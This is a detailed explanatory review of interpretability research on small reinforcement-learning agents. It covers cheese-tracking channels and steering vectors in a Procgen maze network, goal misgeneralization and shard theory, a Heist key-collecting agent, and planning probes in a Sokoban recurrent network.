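P_path = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability of taking the correct step aᵢ from square sᵢ. This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. A three-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71, and a longer path with similar steps would score about the same, so near and distant targets are comparable.

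The researchers removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. These scores are averages per step, not success rates. On a ten-step path, a constant 0.647 gives a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without a pause or a wrong turn, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. The mouse reaches the target more often than that because it can pause or double back on the way.

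Editing several channels worked better than editing one even when the single edit was much larger, so the gain doesn't come only from a stronger signal. This result fits the team's earlier observation that setting channel 55 to zero weakened the pull of the cheese only slightly, as expected if the channels are redundant.

Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. The edits still raised the score there compared with the unedited network, but from a lower starting point. Steering therefore adds to the network's existing tendency to go up and right rather than replacing it.

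Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels, but the edits may also have been less effective because they imitated cheese crudely. Real cheese produces a pattern over several cells in each channel, with different values in different channels, while the edits raised one cell per channel by the same amount. Patching in the activations of all 11 channels from a maze with real cheese at the target would help to separate the two explanations. If the mouse then went to the target as reliably as it goes to real cheese, the crudeness of the edits would explain their weaker effect. If it didn't, some of the information must travel through other channels.

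### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

The researchers also built steering vectors covering all 32,768 activations. Let A(m, c, p) stand for the layer's activations in maze m with the cheese at c and the mouse at p. Write s for the mouse's starting square and ∅ for no cheese. The cheese vector is

v_cheese = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

The researchers added this vector to A(m, c, p), or subtracted it, at every step of the walk. While the mouse is on its starting square, subtraction gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, p differs from s and the terms may not cancel, so the effect on the rest of the walk has to be tested experimentally.

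Subtracting the cheese vector from the activations reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, and the mouse headed for the top right. Adding random numbers of similar size to the same activations made its movements incoherent, so the effect is not just a result of disturbing the layer. Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect.

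This asymmetry counts against the team's initial idea that the vector stood for a general motivation to get cheese, since adding it should then have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. They came to think that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network, while adding it has no effect because the network has already registered the cheese. If so, a cheese vector from one maze should also work in a maze with different walls, as long as the cheese is in the same place. The researchers found that it did, and that it usually kept working if the cheese was within about two squares of the original position, but failed if the cheese was further away.

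They also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. In two of their examples the mouse's action probabilities were nearly identical throughout the maze, and in a third they differed. Mini and colleagues therefore call hiding the cheese an important but incomplete approximation to what the vector does.

The approximation is so good because each cell depends only on a limited patch of the maze. If a cell's patch includes the cheese but neither the mouse nor its starting square, its activation is the same with the mouse in either place, so subtracting the vector gives exactly the value it would have without cheese. A discrepancy can arise only in cells whose patch includes both the cheese and at least one of those two squares. In a large maze with the mouse and its starting square both far from the cheese, there are no such cells, and the edit is mathematically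 the same as deleting the cheese from the picture. The third example, where the two differed, was a 5×5 maze, in which the mouse is never far from the cheese.

For the corner, the researchers altered each maze so that the mouse could reach a square further up in the top right, and compared the result with the original:

v_corner = A(m′, s) − A(m, s)

Here m′ is the altered maze. The order of the terms follows the description in the paper's appendix and fits the effect; the formula in the main text reverses them and includes cheese in only one of the mazes. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner. In one maze where it normally drifted to the right-hand side and stopped too low, it went all the way to the top. Subtracting the vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner. A corner vector from one maze often worked in others, and adding it while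 subtracting the cheese vector in the same run produced both effects.

They suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner, and that the vector raises it. If so, it is odd that subtracting the vector doesn't lower it. Both asymmetries make more sense if the vectors change what the maze appears to contain. When a maze already has cheese, subtracting the cheese vector can remove it, but adding the vector makes no difference. Mazes generally don't have an open path to the extreme top right, so adding the corner vector has an effect and subtracting it doesn't. On this reading, subtracting the corner vector should weaken the pull of the corner in mazes that do have such a path.

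### Belief or motivation

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal and write of steering the network through its "internal motivational API". When they first published these results online, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it could simply encode where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, an agent's belief about its position should change, but its motivation to reach it should not. Channel 55 changes with the cheese's position, as the belief should, so editing it would alter the agent's belief about where the cheese is without altering its motivation.

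Much of the evidence supports this reading. Channel 55 marks the cheese wherever the researchers put it, even where the mouse tends to ignore it. Subtracting the cheese vector has much the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. In large mazes, the cells in this layer can't respond to both the cheese and a distant mouse, although the mouse's choice depends on the distance between them.

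The team replies that the channels do different things. Channels 42, 55 and 88 all mark the cheese, but an artificial mark in channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while channels 55 and 88 have broader and similar effects. Each channel might therefore trigger its own computation that favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. This explanation places the conditions in the layers that read the channels, so the channels themselves could still contain only the cheese's position.

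Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, defended the word "motivation" more directly. He uses it as shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that normally moves with the cheese, so changing the target is one way of changing the motivation. In his view, the word still applies even if channel 55, viewed on its own, seems only to record the cheese's position, because any motivation must eventually break down into steps that are not motivational.

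The reader accepted that point but argued that planting a false belief in an agent that makes complicated plans has no predictable effect on what kind of thing the agent does. Editing the part that sets the agent's values, if it has one, would give much more dependable control. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give control that scales to more capable agents, and said that he was mainly interested in how training forms motivations. By then the disagreement was largely about wording, since both sides accepted that the channels carry the cheese's position and that later layers use it to choose a direction.

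It is still unclear whether these channels also encode how strongly the cheese's position attracts the mouse. Researchers could test this in the same network using pairs of mazes with the cheese in the same place, where the mouse goes to the cheese in one and ignores it in the other. They would patch the 11 channels from the maze where the mouse ignores the cheese into the maze where it fetches it. The mouse should still fetch the cheese if the channels encode only its position, but turn away if they also encode the strength of the attraction. The published comparison, in which patching from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed 11% of decisions, cannot answer this question because it mixes such pairs with pairs where the mouse made the same choice in both mazes.

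A cleaner test would need a new network that uses the cheese's position both to approach it and to avoid it. The network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained in mazes where the cheese was always worth reaching. In the new mazes, the colour of the walls could signal whether the cheese earns or loses 10 points, and there would always be something else worth reaching. An artificial mark in a channel that encodes position alone should then attract the mouse in mazes of one colour and repel it in the other, whereas if the channel encodes a tendency to approach, the mark should attract the mouse in both.

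Another reader proposed repeating the subtraction at successive layers. Subtracting at the input picture would erase the cheese, and the method should keep working in layers that are still identifying what the picture contains. The layer where it stops working would be roughly where the network starts to combine the cheese with a choice of moves, but the test would not show what happens after that layer.

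### What shard theory predicted

The team chose this network partly to test shard theory, the hypothesis that reinforcement learning produces agents made up of many separate influences on their decisions, called shards. According to the theory, training strengthens each shard in the situations where it led to reward, and the shard is most active in similar situations. A mouse rewarded for reaching nearby cheese in the top-right region should therefore be most strongly drawn to cheese that is close to both the mouse and the top-right corner. It should have no single objective that it pursues everywhere.

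Before releasing the results, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, invited readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to put probabilities on what the team would find. He committed to publishing the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches, and said that team members had recorded their own predictions and would share them later. The team's accounts of the experiments include several of its expectations, which had mixed success.

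The clearest success concerned straight-line distance to the cheese. Before the project began, Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment, to check whether this distance matters after controlling for path distance. In the main analysis it did, though the effect was weak and did not hold up in every sample. It is also doubtful that the result favours shard theory in particular. One reader who replied to Turner also expected straight-line distance to matter, reasoning that the network's convolutional design makes "go to the cheese when it is nearby" an easy rule to learn for every part of the image at once. This reader had already discussed the results with the team, so the forecast was not entirely independent, and it wrongly predicted that path distance would not matter.

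The team expected the mouse to be more likely to fetch the cheese when the decision square was close to the training region. An early regression suggested the opposite. They later concluded that this was an artefact of correlated features, and distance on its own had no predictive value. They also expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. They later accepted that its goals were richer than those two. Shard theory can accommodate this by adding more shards, but that flexibility makes the result weak evidence for the theory.

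No one recorded a forecast for the most striking experiment. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, but he tried it before writing down a prediction. Five readers had estimated the probability that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations by editing at most 0.01% of the activations, or three activations at this layer. Their answers ranged from 1% to 40%, though some were answering an earlier version of the question. Editing one activation is well within that limit, but it may not meet the rest of the test. The final version of the question required success in at least three quarters of random mazes, and the edits often failed for targets away from the top-right route. Turner's rough guess was that editing about 11 activations would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes half the time and to the bottom right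 about 14% of the time.

Readers disagreed most about how many goals the network has. TurnTrout asked how likely it was that the network has a single objective that it plans over, and four readers answered 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. The other options were several goals that depend on the situation, or something stranger than either. These answers are hard to score from the experiments, which show that the cheese and the corner both influence the mouse but don't test whether it plans.

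Turner argues that the mouse's attraction to the corner counts against the common view that training picks out the goals that earn the most reward, with the network's biases only breaking ties between them. Going to the corner region did not by itself earn the reward in this network's training mazes, yet a pull towards the corner developed and persisted in mazes where it led away from the cheese. One critic replied that hardly anyone believes biases act only as tie-breakers. The argument also depends on how one describes what the mouse learned. The rule "go to the top right, and take the cheese when it is near" earned full reward in training, and it can count as one goal with a condition attached or as two goals that alternate.

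A better test would follow the mouse's preferences within a single maze. An agent with a fixed goal should not switch between preferring the cheese and preferring the corner after a few steps, unless those steps changed how much walking is involved. Shards that respond to nearness could reverse the preference as the mouse moves. The decision-square statistics use only one choice per maze, so they cannot detect such reversals, but the team's plots of the mouse's action probabilities at every square could. In one maze, the mouse heads for the top-right corner from a square only three steps away from the cheese. This would count as a reversal only if the mouse also heads for the cheese from other squares in that maze where the walk to the cheese is longer and the corner is no further away.

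## How the maze network's last layers choose a direction

The cheese-tracking channels mark where the cheese is, and the network then has seven more convolutions and two fully connected layers in which to choose the mouse's direction. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the output of the last convolution in the network that Mini and colleagues studied. The researcher, who did the work as a final project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme, wanted to find out why the mouse sometimes chooses the cheese and sometimes the corner.

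### Channels for up, down, left and right

The search began with two mazes that differ only in the position of one wall. The route to the cheese starts with a step up in the first maze and a step to the right in the second. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't account for the different moves. Some activations differ a lot between any two mazes, so the method compares each difference with that activation's usual variation across random mazes.

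Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer was much more active when the route started upwards. Each channel in this layer is an 8×8 grid with no negative values, so the researcher measured the channel's activity by adding up all 64 cells. Rotating the two mazes gave eight versions, two of which have a route that starts upwards. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in those two and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. Adding up the cells discards their positions, but this loses little because the channel's high values occur only around the mouse.

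The researcher then tested 2,000 random mazes of the largest size, with the mouse on a random square from which it could move up. In the half with cheese in the training region, the route to the cheese almost certainly led up when the sum was above 30. In the other half, a high sum was a much less reliable sign of this. To see whether this affected the mouse's choices, the researcher put the mouse on decision squares and kept only mazes where the sum was above 30. The table shows the results for channel 121 and channel 73, the latter being one in which high values go with moving right.

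| Channel and position of cheese | Channel points to cheese, mouse follows | Channel points to corner, mouse follows | Channel points to cheese, mouse doesn't follow | Channel points to corner, mouse doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up), training region | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 121 (up), elsewhere | 34.7% | 60.4% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 73 (right), training region | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
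| 73 (right), elsewhere | 33% | 65% | 0% | 2% |

In every row, the mouse moves in the channel's direction in at least 95% of the mazes. The later layers therefore seem to respond to a high value in the same way wherever the cheese is. Where that direction leads depends on the cheese's position. When the cheese is outside the training region, channel 121 points to the corner in 61% of mazes and channel 73 in 67%. The further the cheese is from the corner, the less often channel 121 points to the corner, which matches the regression on the mouse's behaviour.

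These figures are consistent with the finding that the mouse reaches the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with a decision square, because that finding covers mazes of all sizes, while the table covers only the largest mazes, and only those where the channel is strongly active. The contrast between the rows is also somewhat exaggerated, because the decision square tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and the researcher did not control for this.

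The ten channels that differed most between the original two mazes all had some directional meaning. Besides 121 and 73, they included 112 for left, 71 for up, and 123 and 17 for down. Others seemed to combine two directions, such as 7 for up or right. These labels come from the eight rotated mazes. The researcher checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes, but had not picked them for how well they worked.

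### Switching off "up"

The table shows that the channel is correlated with the mouse's moves, but not that it causes them. To test whether it does, the researcher set channel 121 to zero and placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so moving up seldom helps it reach the cheese, and a channel that pushes it upwards should hinder it more than help it. The test used 15×15 mazes because the mouse almost never reaches the bottom-right corner of a 25×25 maze.

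The original agent found the cheese in 40% of 1,000 mazes, and the edited agent found it in 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes only the edited agent succeeded, and in 3.5% only the original did. Some outcomes would change without any edit because the agent samples its moves from its action probabilities, but chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. The four outcomes in the published table add up to only 98%, but the missing 2% is too small to explain the difference.

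The usual objection to zeroing mostly does not apply here, because channel 121 is often close to zero already. The result is good evidence that the channel makes the mouse less likely to reach cheese at the bottom right. It is less direct evidence that the channel pushes the mouse specifically up, because the test measures how often the mouse finds the cheese, not how often it moves up. Comparing the probability of moving up at each square with and without the channel would show whether it does.

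The researcher also zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important in one of the original mazes. The action probabilities changed a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The information may be spread over many more channels. The test is also a poor one because some of the 16 channels are never near zero. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero puts the network in a state that no maze produces.

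From these results the researcher proposes that many separate components each push towards a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes so that the mouse makes the move with the largest total. A reader pointed out that this resembles shard theory, which the researcher had not had in mind. The 4.4% of mazes in which the mouse ignored a strong "up" signal towards the cheese fit the proposal, since other components would sometimes outweigh channel 121. But nobody has measured the separate pushes and shown that their sum predicts the move, though reading the weights of the last layers would make this possible.

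### Where the corner enters the computation

Channel 121 itself often points to the corner, so the convolutional layers must introduce some of the preference for the corner before the fully connected layers receive their input. Although a convolution uses the same weights everywhere, a cell whose receptive field reaches the edge of the picture gets different inputs from one in the middle, so the layers can encode roughly where each cell is on the grid. Trim and Grayston found that the preference persists even without cheese in the maze.

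The fully connected layer's separate weights for each cell could add to this preference, but the network can read the direction channels without them. *Impoola* (2025) replaced the flattening step before this layer with global average pooling, which passes on only each channel's average over the grid. This improved performance on Procgen, particularly generalisation, with the largest gains in games where the picture isn't centred on the player. An agent with this kind of network could still use channel 121, because the channel's average is its sum over the 64 cells divided by 64. It could also still go to the corner if its direction channels pointed there. The higher scores don't show which goal it would pursue when the cheese moves.

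It is unknown why some components point to the corner. The researcher's self-described wild guess is that the mouse first learned to go to the top right and later began to learn to go to the cheese. On this account, once the mouse was finding the cheese every time in training, nothing removed what was left of the earlier goal. Researchers could test this with copies of the network saved during training. If the guess is right, the direction channels should point to the corner even more often in early copies.

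### How far information can travel

A direction channel holds one move, for the mouse's current square. A plan in this layer would probably also mark the corridor ahead, as the Sokoban agent's path channels do. Channel 121 has high values only near the mouse, so it doesn't meet the first of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. Earlier layers might still work out a route and pass on only its first step. Whether they could depends partly on how far they can carry information.

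The following estimate is a new calculation from the layer sizes, not a published measurement. Two public implementations of the mouse's IMPALA design, duo_ai and OpenAI's *ppo_ewma/impala_cnn.py*, use a 3×3 filter for every convolution and a 3×3 window for max-pooling. Neither is the code that trained the mouse. A 3×3 operation can move information by at most one cell in any direction, and the table converts this distance into squares of a 25×25 maze, starting at the cheese-tracking layer.

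| Operations after the cheese-tracking layer | Width of a cell in maze squares | Greatest distance in maze squares |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutions at the end of block 2 | 1.56 | 3.1 |
| One convolution at the start of block 3 | 1.56 | 1.6 |
| Max-pooling in block 3 | 1.56 | 1.6 |
| Four convolutions at the end of block 3 | 3.13 | 12.5 |
| Total | | 18.8 |

The layers up to the cheese-tracking channels add about 8.6 squares, bringing the total for the whole stack of convolutions to about 27. The maze is 25 squares wide, so straight-line distance is no longer a limit by the last convolution.

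In these mazes, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall, counting from zero at the bottom left. The shortest route between opposite corners of the largest maze takes 48 steps, but the same rules also allow a single corridor that runs back and forth across the maze thirteen times and takes 336 steps.

If the network marked the route by passing a signal from each cell to the next along the corridor, the layers after the cheese-tracking layer could carry it at most about 19 squares down a straight corridor, which is less than one crossing of that back-and-forth maze. The signal could go furthest in a staircase-shaped corridor, because a filter also reaches diagonal neighbours and can cut each corner. There it could cover about 37 steps, or 55 using all the convolutions from the start. A 48-step route of this shape is therefore just within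 range if the signal uses all the convolutions, but most winding routes of that length are out of range.

Even these figures are generous, because each cell in the last four convolutions is about three squares wide and can contain parts of two parallel corridors with a wall between them. The network would have to represent the two corridors in different channels, or a signal in one would spread to the other despite the wall.

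The fully connected layer can combine information from opposite ends of the maze in one step. But it operates only once, and the short output layer after it has too few steps to follow a corridor from one piece to the next, so the limit on passing a signal along the corridor remains.

The calculation rules out following a long route one cell at a time, but the network could still work on many parts of the maze at once. One layer could compute which openings of a small region connect to each other, and the next could join neighbouring regions, so the number of steps would grow much more slowly than the length of the route. Alternatively, the network might eliminate only short dead ends and otherwise send the mouse up and to the right, which would give the correct turn at many junctions. If it uses this second method, lengthening a dead end should make the mouse more likely to take the wrong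 turn, even when the correct route stays the same. The length of the dead end should matter much less if the network joins regions.

### Filling in dead ends

Convolutional networks can solve long mazes if they can repeat their convolutions. Another researcher, who was looking for small networks that plan, trained a recurrent convolutional network, which applies the same layers repeatedly. It received a picture of a 9×9 maze with the start and goal marked. The training labels made each pixel white if it was on the path between the two and black otherwise. The network was scored after a random number of repetitions, which rewarded it for producing a usable answer early and improving it later.

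The researcher then ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted its output over 40 repetitions. The plots suggested that the network uses dead-end filling. It appears to mark the start and the goal as positive and every dead end as negative, then spread these marks along the corridors. At a junction, the marks stop until marks have arrived from all but one of the branches. The junction becomes positive if any of those marks is positive and negative otherwise, and the spreading continues.

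A small maze shows how this works. S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall, and the other characters are open squares:

```
S 1 2 3 4 5 G
# # a # # # #
# b j c # # #
```

| Round | New positive marks | New negative marks | Squares still unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S, G | b, c | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a, j |
| 1 | 1, 5 | j | 2, 3, 4, a |
| 2 | 4 | a | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | none | none |

In round 1, square j has negative marks on two of its three sides, so it becomes negative. The junction at 2 can't be marked in round 2, because only square 1 has a mark by then and two branches are still open. By round 3, the junction has a positive mark on its left and a negative one below, so it becomes positive. The positive squares now form the route from S to G.

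The rule as described would fail if the side branch were much longer. Positive marks would then reach junction 2 from both left and right before the negative mark arrived from below, and the rule would spread the positive mark down the dead end. In such cases the network must either do something more or make mistakes. The description is also an interpretation of pictures from only one maze. A proper test would be to block a negative mark partway along a corridor and check whether the final route changes.

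The researcher concluded that the network is technically a learned optimiser, since it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals is too narrow for studying it to reveal much about more capable optimisers. This work led to the study of the Sokoban agent.

This network shows only what convolutions can do. The Procgen mouse never received a picture of the correct path, and its only feedback was the reward for reaching the cheese. It also makes one pass through 15 convolutions per move, so it can't compute for longer when the corridor is longer. Trim and Grayston had the impression that marks spread from the mouse along nearby corridors. This spread might be the beginning of something similar, but the distances above limit how far it could go.

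### An agent with several targets

The mouse has only one object to find. Researchers used Heist, the Procgen maze with keys and locks, to study how an agent represents its target when there are several. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and then reaches a gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers, the same simplification that Hilton and colleagues used for CoinRun, on unlimited levels for about 800 million steps. Its average reward was 9.99 out of 10.

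The agent kept to its order of collecting objects even when it had no need to. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. To find channels that respond to only one kind of object, the researchers ran the agent along a T-shaped maze and swapped the object at the end at every step. In the later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. As the agent moved, the average activations for different objects rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

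To test whether the level of activation selects the target, the researchers added the same number to every activation in a layer. In the fourth layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. The agent still moved competently through the maze. In the second layer, adding just 0.3 sent it to the red key 75% of the time, and an edit to the first layer sent it to the gem in up to 50% of runs. The researchers could not tell in advance which number would select which object.

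The researchers call their explanation spatial gating. In some channels, activations are strongly negative along the corridors to places the agent hasn't visited. When the agent collects an object, the activations in that area rise to near zero. In one channel of the fourth layer, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive number early on makes the activations resemble those after the blue key has gone, which would explain why the agent goes for the green key. It doesn't explain why subtracting a number makes the agent go for the red key, and the researchers say they are uncertain about this.

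A more specific experiment supports the idea. The researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero and left the fourth alone. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Zero is a normal value for these channels, so the result is stronger evidence than the uniform shifts, which may work through a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use.

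The researchers also describe the negative values as suppressing future targets until their turn comes, but the zeroing experiment counts against this description. If negative values held the agent back from an area, removing them should have made the area more attractive. Instead, it made the area less attractive. This result fits better with negative values marking areas that are still worth visiting.

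Linear probes tested where the network turns a target into a move:

| Layer | Accuracy for current target | Accuracy for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolution 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolution 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolution 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutions identify the target and the fully connected layers choose the direction. The first stage is well supported, but the second is less clear because the third convolution predicts the direction almost as well as any later layer. The last row is also puzzling. The researchers say that this layer compresses the information into the action probabilities and the value estimate, but if it contains the action probabilities, the direction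 should be easy to read from it.

### Why the two networks differ

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese in the maze network, whereas the later layers of the Heist network have no channel dedicated to any one object. The Heist researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which might have separated objects that share a channel, but they found no dedicated entries there either. They trained five autoencoders for each of two layers, with four times as many entries as the layer had channels. As with the original channels, editing a single entry could redirect the agent to several kinds of object, though most of these edits needed values beyond the normal range.

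The Heist and mouse networks differ less than they seem to. The first layer of the Heist network also has specialised channels: five identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five identify the red key, and three identify the gem. The network merges this information only later. Cheese is the only object in the mouse's maze, so no experiment there could show whether a channel detects cheese specifically or whatever the agent is looking for. Channel 55 might have marked a key instead if the mouse had been trained to fetch one.

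The tasks are one reason the networks might really differ. In the maze, the cheese is always the target, so a fixed mark for it is enough. In Heist, the target changes three times in a full level, and an agent that finds its way to each object by the same method can reuse the same channels, changing only how strongly they activate. Size could matter as well. The fourth layer of the Heist network has 32 channels, which leaves less room for duplicates than the 128 in the maze network layer that Mini and colleagues studied. The measurements also differed. Mini and colleagues looked for patterns that moved with the cheese, while the T-maze comparison averaged each channel over the whole grid and so could not detect a mark's position.

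Most of the Heist results come from one saved copy of one network, and details of individual channels changed over training. Training the five-layer network on the cheese maze would show whether its size is responsible. If it developed several channels that track the cheese, the number of targets would be the more likely explanation.

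## Plans read from a Sokoban agent's hidden state

Unlike the mouse's network, the Sokoban agent's network, DRC, runs its layers repeatedly before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. If it plans, the plan should form over those repetitions, so researchers can look for it there.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond has no wall or box. The player can't pull boxes. Some mistakes that make a level unsolvable are harder to spot than a box stuck in a corner. For example, a box on the nearest target may block the only corridor to another box. The general form of the game is PSPACE-complete, so it is thought to have no efficient general solution.

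The reward can encourage such mistakes. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the agent gets 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and another 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and 0.01 per step. An agent that always goes for the quickest reward can therefore miss most of the total, while one that foresees the blockage will move the box out of the way first.

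### Three layers, three times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced DRC to find out whether an agent could learn to plan without a model of the game or a network shaped like a search procedure. Its building block is the ConvLSTM, a convolutional layer with a memory. The memory is a stack of grids called the cell state, and learned gates control how much of it each update keeps and how much it overwrites. DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times per move. Each run is called a tick. If iₜ is the encoded board at step t and s is the hidden state (the memories and outputs of all three layers), then

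sₜ,₀ = sₜ₋₁

sₜ,ₙ = f(iₜ, sₜ,ₙ₋₁) for n = 1, 2, 3

and sₜ,₃ passes to the next step. The function f has the same weights at every tick, so the network goes through nine layers of computation per move with the weights of three.

The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives averages and maxima of its own previous output over the whole grid, which lets some information cross the board immediately. After the third tick, fully connected layers compute the action probabilities and the value estimate. The grids keep the board's dimensions, so every square has its own cell in every layer.

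Bush and colleagues studied one DRC(3,3) network, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and studied another in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The networks differ in ways that affect how their results compare.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Symbols for the seven possible contents of a square | Colour image with one pixel per square |
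| Board | 8×8 | 10×10, including a border of walls |
| Cost of a step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Activations that the main probes read | Cell state of one layer | Cell states and outputs of all three layers |
| Levels in the main interventions | Handcrafted, with two possible routes | Standard hard levels |

Both groups trained on 900,000 levels from Boxoban, a public collection of generated puzzles. Its medium and hard levels are the ones that earlier agents failed to solve. The symbolic network solves 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels.

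### Time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They proposed that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 96% for a large residual network and 92% for an ordinary convolutional one. When they held the agent still at the start of a level while its network kept running, the agent solved considerably more levels.

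Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own network. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but with more than 16 the rate declined slightly. The gain was larger in levels with long solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with the six extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

They also noticed that the agent sometimes gives itself extra time to compute by walking in a small loop, returning to where it was without touching a box. Every step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a two-step loop loses 0.2. Leaving discounting aside, the loop makes up for this if it raises the chance of the 10-point bonus by two percentage points. Most of the 13,702 loops they recorded on medium levels began within the first five steps.

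Three experiments suggest that most of this pacing is a way to gain extra computation. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Finally, they retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1. The agent stood still more often when the penalty was smaller, but the total number of steps spent standing or looping stayed roughly constant. The share of levels solved fell from about 70% to 60% in these versions, so the retraining changed more than how the agent delayed.

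None of this shows what the network does with the extra time. It starts each level with an empty memory, and the extra steps might only help it register which squares are walls, which boxes stand on targets, and what lies at the far end of a corridor. A better picture of the board would improve play even if the network then chose its move by rules of thumb.

A behavioural result from Bush and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point but blocks the agent from entering the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half the levels.

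One would expect a delay that grows with the length of the corridor from a computation that follows the corridor. Slow perception alone would not obviously produce this pattern. Nine layers of 3×3 filters can carry information nine squares, and no two squares on an 8×8 board are more than seven apart, counting diagonal steps, so the contents of every square could reach every other square before the first move, whatever the corridor's shape. The trained weights may carry information more slowly than that.

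### Two questions about every square

To look for the plan itself, Bush and colleagues had to guess what form it would take. Since a push affects only neighbouring squares, they guessed that the network would record its plan square by square. They defined two concepts, each with five possible values (up, down, left, right and never):

- Agent approach direction records whether the agent will step onto the square again in this level and, if so, from which direction it will do so next time.
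- Box push direction records whether a box will be pushed off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a board only after the level ended. The labels also change during play, because a square becomes "never" once the agent has crossed it for the last time.

They trained linear probes to read these values from each layer's cell state after the third tick. A 1×1 probe reads the 32 activations at one square and has 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five values. A 3×3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. Baseline probes of both sizes read the board instead of the activations.

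Most squares are "never" for both concepts, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and R is the share of squares with that value that the probe correctly identifies. Macro F1 is the average over the five values, and a probe that always answered "never" would score below 0.2. The scores below are averages calculated from the published results for each value.

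| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

A probe predicts a square's future far better from the network's activations at that square than from the board itself, even when the baseline probe also sees the neighbouring squares. Adding the neighbours helps the baseline much more than it helps the probes on the network, which suggests that the network stores most of its information about a square at that square.

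The baseline is weak, however, because a 1×1 baseline probe receives only the contents of one square, while the network's activations there can depend on the whole board. The comparison shows that the network has done some computation that a small linear probe could not do, but it does not show what kind.

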